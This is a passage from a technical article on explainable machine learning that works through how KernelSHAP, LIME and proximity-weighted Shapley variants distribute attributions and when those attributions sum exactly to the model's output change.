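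With the two constraints in place, the attributions sum to 12 for any interior weights. Equal weights on all fourteen interior masks, for example, give (5.875, 3.875, 1.875, 0.375), so the fourth feature gets credit even though the model ignores it. The equal weights produce differences of 5.5, 3.5, 1.5 and 0, which sum to only 10.5, and the constraints then spread the missing 1.5 evenly over all four features, adding 0.375 to each.

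A null feature j gets zero only if the other features' differences from it add up to the whole total by themselves. Each difference is an average of what one feature adds to sets of the others. Consider what happens to a single output v(T) when one adds these averages together, where T contains t of the d − 1 features other than j. The output enters with a plus sign and weight w(t) once for each feature in T, as the result of adding that feature last. It enters with a minus sign and weight w(t + 1) once for each feature outside T, as the starting point for adding that feature next. For the sum to depend only on v(N) and v(∅) in every game, all the intermediate outputs must cancel:

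t · w(t) = (d − 1 − t) · w(t + 1).

With four features, this means w(2) = w(1)/2 and w(3) = 2w(2) = w(1), so the weights must be in the ratio 2 : 1 : 2, as in the table of kernel weights. The rule determines the interior kernel up to a constant factor. The kernel is U-shaped because null features must get zero attribution, and no other weights based on size alone achieve this for every model. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) uses the same identity in a matrix proof that the regression returns the Shapley value.

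### From cooperative games to LIME's formula

Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau published the result in a 1988 book on econometrics, long before its use in machine learning. Faigle and Grabisch trace the history in *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2018). Hammer and Holzman had already studied linear approximations of games with equal weights and shown that these yield the Banzhaf value when there is no constraint on the sum. Charnes and colleagues added the constraint, solved the problem for all positive weights that depend only on coalition size, and identified the Shapley value as one case.

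Faigle and Grabisch's paper prints the weights as C(d−2, s−1) instead of 1/C(d−2, s−1), so they need to be inverted before use. In the running example, the printed weights would be in the ratio 1 : 2 : 1 and the null feature would get 0.75.

Lundberg and Lee reached the kernel by starting from LIME's objective. In 2016, they reported that its solution satisfies axioms from game theory when the loss is squared error, the kernel is the Shapley kernel and there is no penalty. In their 2017 paper, they state this as a theorem and name the method Kernel SHAP (later authors mostly write KernelSHAP). They say in a footnote that they discovered the equivalent formulation by Charnes and colleagues while preparing the manuscript. They also offer an intuition for why a regression should work. The Shapley value is a difference between two means, and a mean is the least-squares estimate for a set of numbers.

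### The comparison on two decision trees

In the 2016 paper, Lundberg and Lee also asked whether any reasonable local kernel would give similar attributions. They explained one prediction from each of two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its input features and one that used only 3 of 100. They repeated the estimates 200 times for each number of model evaluations and plotted three features per tree.

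LIME's attributions differed noticeably from the Shapley values in size on the sparse tree, and some even had the opposite sign on the dense tree. Lundberg and Lee attribute this to the kernel, but the implementations also differed. They ran LIME through its own open-source code and estimated the Shapley values with a debiased lasso, a penalised regression that corrects for the shrinkage caused by the penalty. The treatment of the penalty, and perhaps the sampling of the masks, could therefore have contributed. The 2017 paper repeats the comparison with the same two kinds of estimator and shows one feature per tree.

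A change of weights alone can reverse the sign of an attribution. In Lundberg and Lee's sickness score, fever or cough alone scores 5 and both together score 2. For a patient with both, each symptom has a Shapley value of 5 − 8/2 = +1, but a very narrow proximity kernel gives each symptom 2 − 5 = −3. Both signs are right. The negative sign reflects that curing one symptom would raise this patient's score, and the positive sign reflects that having both symptoms gives a higher score than having neither.

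### What stays exact when only some masks are evaluated

Twenty features have more than a million masks, so KernelSHAP normally runs the model on a sample of them. In its basic form, it draws interior masks with probability proportional to the Shapley kernel and weights every drawn mask equally in the fit, so the effective weight is the Shapley kernel.

The constraints need only v(N) and v(∅), as Covert and Lee point out, so two runs of the model are enough to make the sum exact, however few interior masks the sample contains. An exact sum is therefore no evidence that the individual attributions are accurate. Suppose an analyst evaluates the two end masks in the running example, along with the masks {1}, {2} and {3} and their complements. The fit gives (7, 5, 3, −3). These attributions add up to 12, but all four are wrong, and the null feature appears to have a substantial negative effect.

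No sampling scheme can rule out large relative errors on every model. Musco and Witter describe a game that is zero on every mask except possibly one. Its Shapley values are all zero unless that mask is nonzero, and an analyst can find out only by evaluating it.

On ordinary models, however, the sampling scheme greatly affects accuracy. Covert and Lee proposed paired sampling for KernelSHAP, which includes the complement of every sampled mask. When Musco and Witter compared their own implementations with and without pairing on eight datasets, pairing reduced the mean squared error by factors of about 4 to 44. Research from 2025 and 2026 explains why pairing helps.

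Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) proved in *Shapley Values* that paired KernelSHAP is exact for any model whose interactions involve at most two features, as long as the sample includes d − 1 linearly independent masks and their complements. If the running example had no three-way interaction, the masks that gave (7, 5, 3, −3) would give the exact values, (4, 2, 0, 0).

The reason is that the Shapley value depends only on what Fumagalli and colleagues call the odd part of the game, which is half the difference between a mask's output and its complement's. Pairing isolates this part. For an interaction between two features, the odd part is

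[x₁x₂ − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)] / 2 = (x₁ + x₂ − 1) / 2,

which is linear, so a linear surrogate reproduces it perfectly. An interaction among three features leaves a non-linear remainder, and this causes the errors in the example. In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli and colleagues prove a related result for models of any kind: paired KernelSHAP returns exactly the same estimates as a fit that also includes a term for every pair of features.

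Pairing doesn't guarantee that null features get zero, as the −3 shows. Errors from one part of a model can also affect features that play no role in it. Mayer and Wüthrich built a model with five features in which the first two interact only with each other. With 100 sampled pairs, KernelSHAP estimated the first feature's attribution as −0.859 instead of −0.815, because of the more complicated interactions among the other three.

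Averaging over random orders of arrival avoids this problem. A single order and its reverse gave the exact values for the first two features. Null features also get exactly zero, and the sum stays exact. But every order requires evaluating the model at each step. In a test with ten features, Mayer and Wüthrich found KernelSHAP more accurate for the same number of model evaluations.

Newer estimators improve accuracy while keeping the constraints. Musco and Witter's Leverage SHAP picks the number of features to keep, with all sizes from 1 to d − 1 equally likely, then picks a mask of that size. It samples middle-sized masks more often than KernelSHAP does and corrects for this in the weights. Its sum is exact for every sample, and its average error was about half that of the optimised KernelSHAP in the SHAP software library. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli and colleagues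 introduce OddSHAP, which adds selected higher-order terms to the regression and also enforces the exact total at any sample size. With about 100 evaluations per feature, it had the best average rank of eleven estimators on eight benchmarks.

*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) chooses each new pair of masks based on the outputs so far. It fits a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model, to the game and reports the fitted model's Shapley values as the estimate. At equal total computing time, this beat the leading fixed sampling schemes when a single model evaluation took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations were enough. Such an estimator's attributions sum to the change in the fitted model's output from the empty mask to the full mask. This equals the change in the original model's output if the fitted model reproduces v(∅) and v(N), the same two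 outputs that KernelSHAP's constraints fix.

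## What LIME's coefficients add up to at each kernel width

KernelSHAP's sum is exact because infinite weights force the surrogate to match the model on the full and empty masks. LIME has finite weights and a free intercept, so its surrogate usually matches the model on neither. The total of LIME's attributions still follows a simple rule when the analyst fits the surrogate without a ridge penalty and uses enough masked copies for sampling noise to vanish.

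### The sum as the slope of a line

In all of the package's default settings, a mask's effective weight depends only on how many features it keeps. Let v̄(s) be the average output over all masks that keep s features. In the running example:

| Features kept, s | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output v̄(s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 5 | 12 |

LIME's attributions sum to d times the slope of a line fitted to these points, where each size s is weighted by W(s), the total effective weight of its masks.

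At the best fit, the weighted errors g(S) − v(S) sum to zero over all masks because the intercept is free. For each feature i, they also sum to zero over the masks that keep i, because bᵢ is free. Adding up these d feature conditions counts each mask once for every feature it keeps, so the weighted errors multiplied by mask size also sum to zero.

Next, group the masks by size. Each feature appears in a share s/d of the masks of size s, so the surrogate's average output at that size is b₀ + s·(Σbᵢ)/d. The conditions become

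sum over s of W(s) · [b₀ + s·(Σbᵢ)/d − v̄(s)] = 0,

sum over s of s · W(s) · [b₀ + s·(Σbᵢ)/d − v̄(s)] = 0.

These are the standard equations for fitting a line with intercept b₀ and slope (Σbᵢ)/d. If all sixteen masks in the example have equal weight, the slope is 2.625 and the attributions sum to 10.5.

Completeness requires the slope of the line that joins the first point to the last, which is 12/4 = 3 in the example. But the fitted slope also depends on the points in between:

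slope = sum of W(s)·(s − s̄)·v̄(s), divided by the sum of W(s)·(s − s̄)²,

where s̄ is the weighted average size. If W(s) is positive, v̄(s) drops out of this formula only when s equals s̄. With three or more features, there are at least two sizes between empty and full, and s̄ can't equal both. So the outputs of some interior masks always affect the sum, although they have no effect on v(N) − v(∅). No finite, positive weights of this kind are therefore complete for every game.

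Covert and colleagues make the stronger claim that a weighted fit is complete only if the full and empty masks both have infinite weight. This is not quite right for two features, where the only interior size is 1. That is also the average size whenever the full and empty masks have equal weight, so any equal, finite weights on those two masks make the sum exact and return the Shapley values. This exception doesn't apply to LIME's kernel when all masks are equally likely, because at any finite width the kernel gives the full mask more weight than the empty one.

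Another exception can occur when some weights are zero, which Covert and colleagues' assumptions allow. Suppose there are four features and the kernel gives weight only to masks that keep zero, two or four of them, with equal weights on the full and empty masks. Then s̄ = 2, and the sum is exact. In the example, the attributions are (5.5, 3.5, 1.5, 1.5), so the null feature gets as much as feature 3.

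### An exact formula for the Hamming-distance kernel

The Hamming-distance kernel effectively weights masks as if each feature were kept independently with probability p. Because of this independence, the least-squares coefficient of feature i is the average output over masks that keep i minus the average over masks that remove it.

Consider what one interaction coefficient m(T) adds to this difference. If T contains i, the amount m(T) never appears when i is missing. When i is present, it appears if the mask also keeps the other |T| − 1 members, which happens with probability p^(|T|−1). If T doesn't contain i, it adds the same amount to both averages and cancels. Therefore

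bᵢ = sum over all sets T containing i of m(T) · p^(|T|−1).

Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, derived a more general form of this result, in which each player can have a different probability of joining. They call the coefficients weighted Banzhaf indexes. The formula gives the ordinary Banzhaf values at p = 1/2, which corresponds to an unlimited kernel width, and it gives null features zero at every p.

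*Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) uses the unweighted regression to estimate Banzhaf values. It describes Hammer and Holzman's earlier theorem as limited to games whose outputs are 0 or 1 and never fall when a player joins. But the link between this regression and Banzhaf values was already known for arbitrary games, because Marichal and Mathonet's formula has no such restriction and Covert and colleagues had separately proved the unweighted case.

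To find the sum, let h(p) be the expected output when a mask keeps each feature with probability p. An interaction among |T| features appears with probability p^|T|, so

h(p) = sum over all T of m(T) · p^|T|.

This curve starts at h(0) = v(∅) and ends at h(1) = v(N). Adding the attributions includes m(T)·p^(|T|−1) once for each member of T, and the result is the derivative of h:

Σbᵢ = sum over all T of |T| · m(T) · p^(|T|−1) = h′(p).

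The surrogate's average output must equal the model's, so b₀ + p·h′(p) = h(p). The intercept b₀ is therefore the height at 0 of the tangent to the curve h at p, and the tangent's height at 1 is the surrogate's value at the original input. LIME replaces h, which runs from the baseline to the prediction, with this tangent.

### The example from wide to narrow

In the running example, h(p) = 2p + 4p² + 6p³, so the attributions sum to 2 + 8p + 18p². The correct total is 12 at every width:

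| σ | p | Attributions | Sum | Surrogate at baseline (b₀) | Surrogate at input | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unlimited | 0.5 | 5.5, 3.5, 1.5, 0 | 10.5 | −2.5 | 8 | −1.5 |
| 2.12 | 5/9 | 6.07, 4.07, 1.85, 0 | 12 | −3.29 | 8.71 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 8.13, 6.13, 3.21, 0 | 17.47 | −6.83 | 10.64 | +5.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 11.71, 9.71, 5.79, 0 | 27.21 | −15.22 | 11.99 | +15.21 |
| towards 0 | towards 1 | 12, 10, 6, 0 | 28 | −16 | 12 | +16 |

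As the kernel narrows, the surrogate's value at the input rises from 8 to the correct 12. Its value at the baseline moves away from the correct value, from −2.5 to −16, because masks near the baseline have almost no weight. Someone who checks only the prediction at the input, which is the comparison the package offers to print, would see the surrogate steadily improve even as the sum of the attributions gets worse.

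At p = 5/9 the sum is exactly 12. The attributions are close to but not equal to the Shapley values (6, 4, 2, 0), and the surrogate is 3.29 too low at both ends. Every game has at least one p where the sum is exact because, by the mean value theorem, a smooth curve must somewhere have the same slope as the line joining its ends. But that p depends on the game, and a proximity kernel on evenly drawn masks can only reach values above 1/2. For example, if the only interactions are −3 for one pair and +1 for a triple containing it, the sum is exact only at p = 0.42.

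### How often the sum counts each interaction

Subtracting v(N) − v(∅), which includes each interaction coefficient once, gives the gap:

gap = sum over all nonempty T of m(T) · (|T| · p^(|T|−1) − 1).

So the sum counts an interaction |T|·p^(|T|−1) times, where a complete method would count it once:

| Features in the interaction | No kernel (p = 0.5) | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ towards 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
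| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.46 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.60 | 2.89 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 1.43 | 4.65 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 8.49 | 10 |

Without a kernel, the sum of LIME's coefficients is exact for models with at most pairwise interactions, but it leaves out nearly all of the effect of interactions among many features. With a very narrow kernel, the sum includes every interaction once for each feature involved. At widths in between, the sum can overstate one interaction and understate another of the same sign. At σ = 1, for example, it overstates a positive interaction among five features and understates one among ten.

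Interaction coefficients can be negative, so the total can be too high or too low in either regime. Interactions can also reverse the sign of a single attribution. In Lundberg and Lee's sickness score, each symptom gets 5 − 8p, which is zero at p = 0.625 (σ ≈ 1.4) and negative for any narrower kernel. Garreau and von Luxburg found similar cancellations in LIME for tables, where a column's coefficient vanishes at certain widths. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) plotted the coefficient of the word "came" in one document. It was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, which is not far below the default of 0.25.

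In *Influence and Interaction Indexes for Pseudo-Boolean Functions*, Marichal and Mathonet (2014) define the influence of a group of players as the average change in output when the group joins a random coalition of outsiders. The group of all features has no outsiders, so its influence is v(N) − v(∅) at every p. The gap can therefore also be read as the difference between the sum of the features' separate influences and their joint influence.

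Merging features can therefore change the total, even when the model and the image stay the same. If an image segmentation puts features 1 and 2 of the example into one patch, y, the model's formula becomes 6y + 6yx₃. The attributions then sum to 12 instead of 10.5 with no kernel, and to 18 instead of 28 with a very narrow kernel.

### One value of p against all of them

The Shapley value also fits this description. Averaging p^(|T|−1) evenly over p from 0 to 1 gives 1/|T|, the share of m(T) that each member of T receives under the Shapley value. Marichal and Mathonet therefore describe the Shapley value as the average of the weighted Banzhaf values over all p. Shapley values sum to the average slope of h between 0 and 1, which equals h(1) − h(0) however the curve bends, whereas LIME's coefficients sum to the slope at a single point.

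The result of this average depends on all features sharing the same p. Marichal and Mathonet show that if each feature had its own probability, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the average would be the Banzhaf value. Each feature would then be present half the time, independently of the others, so all masks would be equally likely.

Other distributions of p produce other attribution rules. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the Beta Shapley values, which use Beta distributions, as one example. For the attributions to sum exactly, every interaction must be counted once, which requires the average of p^(t−1) to be 1/t for every size t up to d. For pairs, the average of p must be 1/2, and for triples, the average of p² must be 1/3. A fixed p = 1/2 meets the requirement for pairs but not for triples, because its square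 is 1/4, so p must vary when there are three or more features. Any distribution that meets all the requirements gives each member of T the share 1/|T|, so it produces the Shapley values.

### The package's default kernels

The package uses cosine distance for images and text, so the formula in p doesn't apply there. The slope rule does. Solving the fit for the running example with each set of defaults, again with unlimited copies and no penalty, gives:

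| Defaults | Attributions | Sum | Surrogate at baseline | Surrogate at input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 7.48, 5.48, 2.76, 0.17 | 15.89 | −6.07 | 9.82 |
| Text | 6.37, 4.37, 1.50, −1.61 | 10.62 | −3.12 | 7.50 |
| Tables | 3.69, 1.69, 0.52, 0 | 5.91 | −0.65 | 5.26 |

For tables, v(S) is the output averaged over the random draws. The same game produces totals ranging from about half the correct value of 12 to about a third above it, only because the package draws and weights the masks differently for each type of data. None of the surrogates matches the prediction at the input either.

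The null feature also gets a nonzero attribution for images and text. Covert and colleagues point out that an arbitrary kernel can cause this. With a free intercept, the null feature gets zero in every game only if its chance of being present is a linear function of how many other features are present. Otherwise, its presence carries information about the other features that their linear terms miss, and the regression can fit part of the model's nonlinearity by giving the null feature a nonzero coefficient.

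With the image defaults, the chance that feature 4 is present falls from 99.8% to 79%, 63% and 54% as the number of other features present rises from zero to three. These values don't lie on a straight line, so feature 4 gets a coefficient of 0.17. Tables don't have this problem, because with independent coin flips the chance is constant. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that tabular LIME gives unused columns zero weight, apart from sampling noise.

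Text is worse in this example because the package always removes at least one word from each random copy. If a copy keeps the other three words, word 4 must be missing. Word 4 is therefore almost always missing when the model's output is highest, and the regression gives this irrelevant word a coefficient of −1.61. Mardaoui and Garreau show that the coefficients of irrelevant words shrink in proportion to 1/d when the kernel is wide, so the problem should be much smaller in longer texts.

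### Larger images and texts

*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) derives exact large-sample coefficients for the package's image kernel. Its formula for a patch outside an interaction reproduces the 0.17 above, with 0.04 from the pair and 0.13 from the triple.

Garreau and Mardaoui applied the theory to a simple detector that outputs 1 if all pixels of a certain shape are bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape extends over t patches, the detector is a single interaction among those patches, and with a wide kernel each patch gets about 1/2^(t−1). In experiments on a handwritten digit, with the default settings and 1,000 copies, LIME's coefficients agreed with the theory. Garreau and Mardaoui describe the importance as evenly divided among the patches. The shares are equal, but their total depends on the number of patches. Two patches get 1/2 each, which adds up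 to the detector's full output of 1, while five patches get 1/16 each, which adds up to 0.31. A finer segmentation therefore makes the same detection look less important overall.

The default kernel changes these totals only moderately. For an image with 20 patches, the slope rule gives a total of 1.08 for two patches and 0.41 for five, compared with 1 and 0.31 without a kernel. In larger images, the default attributions are fairly close to Banzhaf values, although the relative difference grows with the size of the interaction.

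*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) compares the matrices that turn a game's outputs into attributions and finds almost no difference between LIME's and the Banzhaf value's, at all default widths and for 10 to 25 features. One reason for caution is that the kernels it compares are wider than the package's. The paper writes the weight as exp(−D²/σ²) and sets σ² to 0.25 for images and 25 for text, whereas the package's defaults amount to σ² = 0.125 for both. Another is that it measures absolute differences between matrices whose entries are tiny. By the paper's formula, the norm of the Banzhaf matrix for d features is 1/2^(d/2−1), or about 0.002 for 20 features, so a difference close to zero can still be large in relative terms.

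The same paper finds numerically that LIME approaches the leave-one-out attributions (12, 10, 6, 0 in the example) as the width shrinks, but gives no proof. For the Hamming-distance kernel, this follows from the formula for bᵢ. As p approaches 1, each bᵢ approaches the sum of all coefficients m(T) that involve i, which equals the drop in output when i alone is removed.

For text, the way the package draws masks preserves more of the large interactions. In the limit of a wide kernel and many words, Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas give each of t interacting words about 6/((t + 1)(t + 2)) of the interaction. Five words together get 0.71 of it, compared with 0.31 for five image patches. Averaging the weighted Banzhaf values over p with the Beta density 6p(1 − p) gives the same result. This density favours middle values of p but covers the full range, so the average comes closer to the Shapley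 value than a single p does.

### Linear models

If the model has no interactions between the mask variables, the gap is zero at every kernel width. Garreau and Mardaoui proved this for image models that are linear in the pixels. Each patch's coefficient is exactly the amount that restoring the patch adds to the output, and it doesn't depend on the kernel width.

They also tested how far this carries over to neural networks by comparing LIME with integrated gradients, a complete method that averages the model's gradient along the straight line from baseline to input. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they compared each method's top five patches, measuring overlap as the number of patches in both lists divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.99 for a network with one layer and 0.71 for one with twelve. For three larger networks on photographs, it was between 0.35 and 0.43, still several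 times what chance would give. But they note that the coefficients themselves differed considerably, so two methods can agree on which patches matter most even when only one produces attributions that add up exactly.

Even a linear text classifier can have a gap because of how it represents documents. Mardaoui and Garreau study models based on TF-IDF, which scores each word by its frequency in the document and its rarity elsewhere, then rescales the scores so that their vector has a fixed length. Removing some words therefore increases the scores of those that remain, which creates interactions between words.

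For a wide kernel, they estimate that each word's coefficient is about 1.36 times its contribution to the classifier's output. This estimate neglects a small effect, of order 1/d, that each word has on every other word's coefficient. These effects can add up over d words, so we can't conclude that the attributions sum to 1.36 times the output. The slope rule gives the total more directly. In a long text without dominant words, keeping a share u of the words leaves an average output of about √u times the original. If all shares are equally likely, the best-fitting straight line to √u has a slope of 0.8, so the attributions sum to roughly 80% of the change in output.

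### What the ridge penalty adds

The ridge penalty pulls the sum towards zero. If M is the combined kernel weight of all copies and λ is the penalty strength, the penalty multiplies the sum by

A/(A + λ), where A = M · (variance of the number of features kept) / d.

The variance here is weighted. With coin-flip weights, A is M·p(1 − p), and every attribution shrinks by the same factor. The attributions then sum to less than the change in output, even for a model with no interactions.

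With the default image kernel and 1,000 copies, the penalty lowers the example's sum only from 15.9 to 15.7, and both of Garreau's papers with Mardaoui leave it out of the analysis. With a narrow kernel, the shrinkage that Tan and colleagues describe dominates.

With the Hamming-distance kernel, 1,000 copies and λ = 1, the example behaves as follows:

| σ | Sum without penalty | Shrinkage factor | Sum with penalty |
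|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.47 | 0.98 | 17.07 |
| 0.5 | 27.21 | 0.54 | 14.77 |
| 0.25 | 28.00 | 0.000007 | 0.0002 |

As the kernel narrows, the sum of LIME's coefficients first rises because LIME counts the interactions more than once, then falls sharply because of the penalty. As it falls, it passes through the correct total of 12 at σ ≈ 0.476, where the attributions are (5.16, 4.28, 2.56, 0). They add up correctly there only because the penalty happens to cancel the overcounting. With 5,000 copies instead of 1,000, the sum would cross 12 at a smaller width.

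## Why multiplying Shapley weights by a proximity kernel breaks the sum

LIME puts its locality into the weights of a regression, and its attributions then sum to the slope of a fitted line. It might seem safer to start from the Shapley value, which is already complete, and make that local. The Shapley value is a weighted average of marginal contributions, so an analyst could multiply each weight by a kernel that favours coalitions close to the input. With w(s) = s!(d − s − 1)!/d! as the Shapley weight of a coalition of s features, the attribution becomes

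uᵢ = sum over all S without i of w(|S|) · π(S) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

In *GRALIS*, Fanale (2026) presents a method for explaining image classifiers that multiplies Shapley weights by a proximity kernel, and proves that the kernel breaks the exact additivity of the attributions.

In the running example, the Hamming-distance kernel with σ = 1 divides the weight by e for every masked feature. The attributions are then (1.38, 1.09, 0.62, 0), which sum to 3.09 instead of 12. The kernel has made all the weights smaller, so each feature's weights no longer sum to 1. Dividing each attribution by its feature's total weight corrects for this but does not restore the sum of 12. It gives (9.66, 7.66, 4.34, 0), which sum to 21.66.

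### Weighting steps and weighting orders

The Shapley value averages over orders of arrival, and within each order the credits sum to v(N) − v(∅). The kernel acts on single steps inside an order, according to the coalition that the arriving feature joins. Two orders of the running example show the effect:

| Step | Kernel value | Credit in order 1, 2, 3, 4 | Weighted | Credit in order 4, 1, 2, 3 | Weighted |
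|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 2 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 4 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.135 | 6 | 0.81 | 4 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.368 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2.21 |
| Total | | 12 | 1.05 | 12 | 2.85 |

Features 1, 2 and 3 receive the same credits in both orders. Feature 4 never changes the output, but moving it from last to first nearly triples the weighted total because the other features then join larger coalitions.

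Without a kernel, every intermediate output v(T) appears twice in the sum for a given feature order, with a plus sign in the step that arrives at T and a minus sign in the step that leaves T, so it cancels. The kernel multiplies the arriving step by the weight of the previous coalition and the leaving step by π(T). Unless the two weights are equal, some of v(T) is left over.

The sum stays exact if all the steps of an order are multiplied by the same number, the order's probability ρ. The order's credits then contribute ρ · [v(N) − v(∅)] to the sum, and the probabilities of all the orders add up to 1. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, give this proof for any probabilities. For example, suppose feature 1 must arrive before feature 2 and all the orders that respect this are equally likely. The attributions are (2, 8, 2, 0),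 which still sum to 12. Game theorists call these averages random-order values. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) uses them to give some players priority over others, which gives up symmetry but keeps the sum exact.

Putting the proximity weights on whole feature orders does not make the Shapley value local if the kernel depends only on the number of masked features. Every order starts at the baseline, ends at the input and passes through exactly one coalition of each size. All orders therefore get the same weight, however one combines the kernel values along the way, and the result is the ordinary Shapley value.

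### The only kernel that works without division

Fanale's Proposition 3.18 covers kernels of any form, including those that treat features differently. It states that the attributions uᵢ sum to v(N) − v(∅) in every game only if the kernel equals 1 on every coalition except possibly N itself.

To prove it, add up all the uᵢ and collect everything that multiplies a particular output v(T), where T has t features and is neither empty nor full. The output enters with weight w(t − 1) · π(T \ {i}) for each feature i in T, as the result of adding that feature. It enters with weight −w(t) · π(T) for each of the d − t features outside T, as the starting point for adding that feature. The Shapley weights satisfy (d − t) · w(t) = t · w(t − 1), so the total coefficient of v(T) is

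w(t − 1) · [sum over i in T of π(T \ {i}) − t · π(T)].

For the sum to be exact in every game, this coefficient must be zero, so π(T) must equal the average of the kernel over the coalitions formed by removing one feature from T. The coefficient of v(∅) is −π(∅), which must be −1, so π(∅) = 1. The kernel must then be 1 for every one-feature coalition, because removing its only feature leaves the empty set. For every two-feature coalition it is an average of ones, and the same argument gives 1 for all larger coalitions up to d − 1 features. The coefficient of v(N) is the average of the kernel over the coalitions of d − 1 features, so it is 1, as required.

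The kernel's value at N, the original input, never appears in this formula because no feature is left to join the full coalition. LIME's kernels give that input a weight of 1 and all other masks less, so every kernel weight that does appear is below the correct value of 1.

In the running example, v(N) enters the sum with a coefficient of 0.368 instead of 1, so its contribution falls from 12 to 4.41. The intermediate outputs, which should cancel, subtract another 1.32, leaving a sum of 3.09.

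The proposition shows only that some game must break the sum. But when no feature ever lowers the output, a kernel below 1 can only shrink the terms, so the sum falls short whenever the output changes. This can happen even without interactions. For the model v = x₁ with four features, the attribution is 0.14 instead of 1, whereas LIME without a penalty recovers linear models exactly at any kernel width. An attribution can also fall outside the range of the feature's marginal contributions. In the running example, feature 1 adds at least 2 to every coalition, but its attribution is 1.38.

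### Dividing by the total weight

Dividing uᵢ by its total weight fixes these last two defects. Let Zᵢ be that total, the sum of w(|S|) · π(S) over all S without i. Then uᵢ/Zᵢ is a weighted average of feature i's marginal contributions, so it is exact for linear models and can't fall outside the range of those contributions. Fanale points out that Proposition 3.18 doesn't apply to it.

If the kernel depends only on a coalition's size, the sum has a simple form. There are 1/w(s) ways to add one feature to a coalition of s features, so the Shapley weights take a plain average over all of them. In these steps, every coalition of s features serves equally often as the starting point, and every coalition of s + 1 features equally often as the result. The average step is therefore v̄(s + 1) − v̄(s), where v̄(s) is the average output over all masks that keep s features. Writing k(s) for the kernel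 at size s and k̄ for the average of k(0), …, k(d − 1), every Zᵢ equals k̄ and

sum of uᵢ/Zᵢ = sum over s from 0 to d − 1 of [k(s)/k̄] · [v̄(s + 1) − v̄(s)].

The example then works out as follows:

| Features already present, s | Rise in average output | k(s) | k(s)/k̄ | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 0.050 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 0.135 | 0.95 | 3.16 |
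| 3 | 7 | 0.368 | 2.58 | 18.03 |
| Total | 12 | | | 21.66 |

Without the kernel, the rises add up to the correct total. The kernel gives the last rise more than two and a half times its normal weight and the first almost none. Since a model can have any rises, the sum is exact in every game only if k(s)/k̄ = 1 at every size. Among kernels of this type, dividing by k̄ therefore restores the exact sum only for those that are constant but not equal to 1.

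In game theory, a semivalue is an average whose weights depend only on coalition size. Gevaert and Saeys note that the Shapley value is the only complete semivalue.

The sum can be too high or too low, depending on when the model's output rises as features are added. If a model outputs 1 only when all four features are present, the whole rise comes with the last feature, and the attributions sum to 2.58. If it outputs 1 as soon as any feature is present, the whole rise comes with the first feature, and they sum to 0.13. The correct total is 1 in both cases. *Probabilistic values for simplicial complexes* (2020) calls a value "pessimistic" for a game when its sum falls below v(N), so the same kernel is pessimistic for the second model but gives too large a sum for the first.

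The kernel width changes the running example's sum as follows:

| σ | Shapley weights × kernel | Same, after division | LIME's regression, same kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| unlimited | 12 | 12 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 8.21 | 14.75 | 12.19 |
| 1 | 3.09 | 21.66 | 17.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 27.73 | 27.21 |
| towards 0 | 0 | 28 | 28 |

After division, the attributions move from the Shapley values to the leave-one-out values (12, 10, 6, 0) as the kernel narrows. LIME's attributions move to the same leave-one-out values, but from the Banzhaf values. At σ = 1, the Shapley version is more local. The average coalition that a feature joins contains 83% of the other features, against 73% in LIME's regression. This is because, before any kernel is applied, the Shapley version gives all coalition sizes equal weight, while the regression gives most of its weight to middle sizes, where most masks are. The same kernel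 therefore shifts the Shapley version's weight further towards large coalitions. With only two features, the methods give the same attributions.

### Two features and the condition a² = bc

Kernels that treat features differently can preserve the sum in more cases. With two features, let the kernel be a at the empty set, b at {1} and c at {2}. Feature 1 can join the empty set or {2}, with weights a/(a + c) and c/(a + c) after division. Feature 2 can join the empty set or {1}, with weights a/(a + b) and b/(a + b).

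The output v({1}) enters the sum with a plus sign when feature 1 joins the empty set and with a minus sign when feature 2 joins {1}. It cancels if

a/(a + c) = b/(a + b), which simplifies to a² = bc.

The condition for v({2}) is the same, and once both outputs cancel, v(N) and v(∅) have the right coefficients as well. Fanale's example is a = 1, b = 2 and c = 1/2. The attributions are then

- feature 1: ⅔ · [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ⅓ · [v(N) − v({2})];
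- feature 2: ⅓ · [v({2}) − v(∅)] + ⅔ · [v(N) − v({1})].

The attributions sum to v(N) − v(∅) in every game, even though the kernel isn't constant. This kernel makes the order "1, then 2" twice as likely as "2, then 1". Both steps of each order carry the same weight, so the result is a random-order value written in kernel form.

The condition a² = bc isn't much use for locality. A proximity kernel centred on the input gives the empty mask a smaller weight (a) than either single feature (b and c), so a² is smaller than bc and the sum is wrong in some game. A kernel centred on the baseline makes a the largest of the three, so a² is larger than bc and the sum is again wrong in some game.

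### Weber's condition

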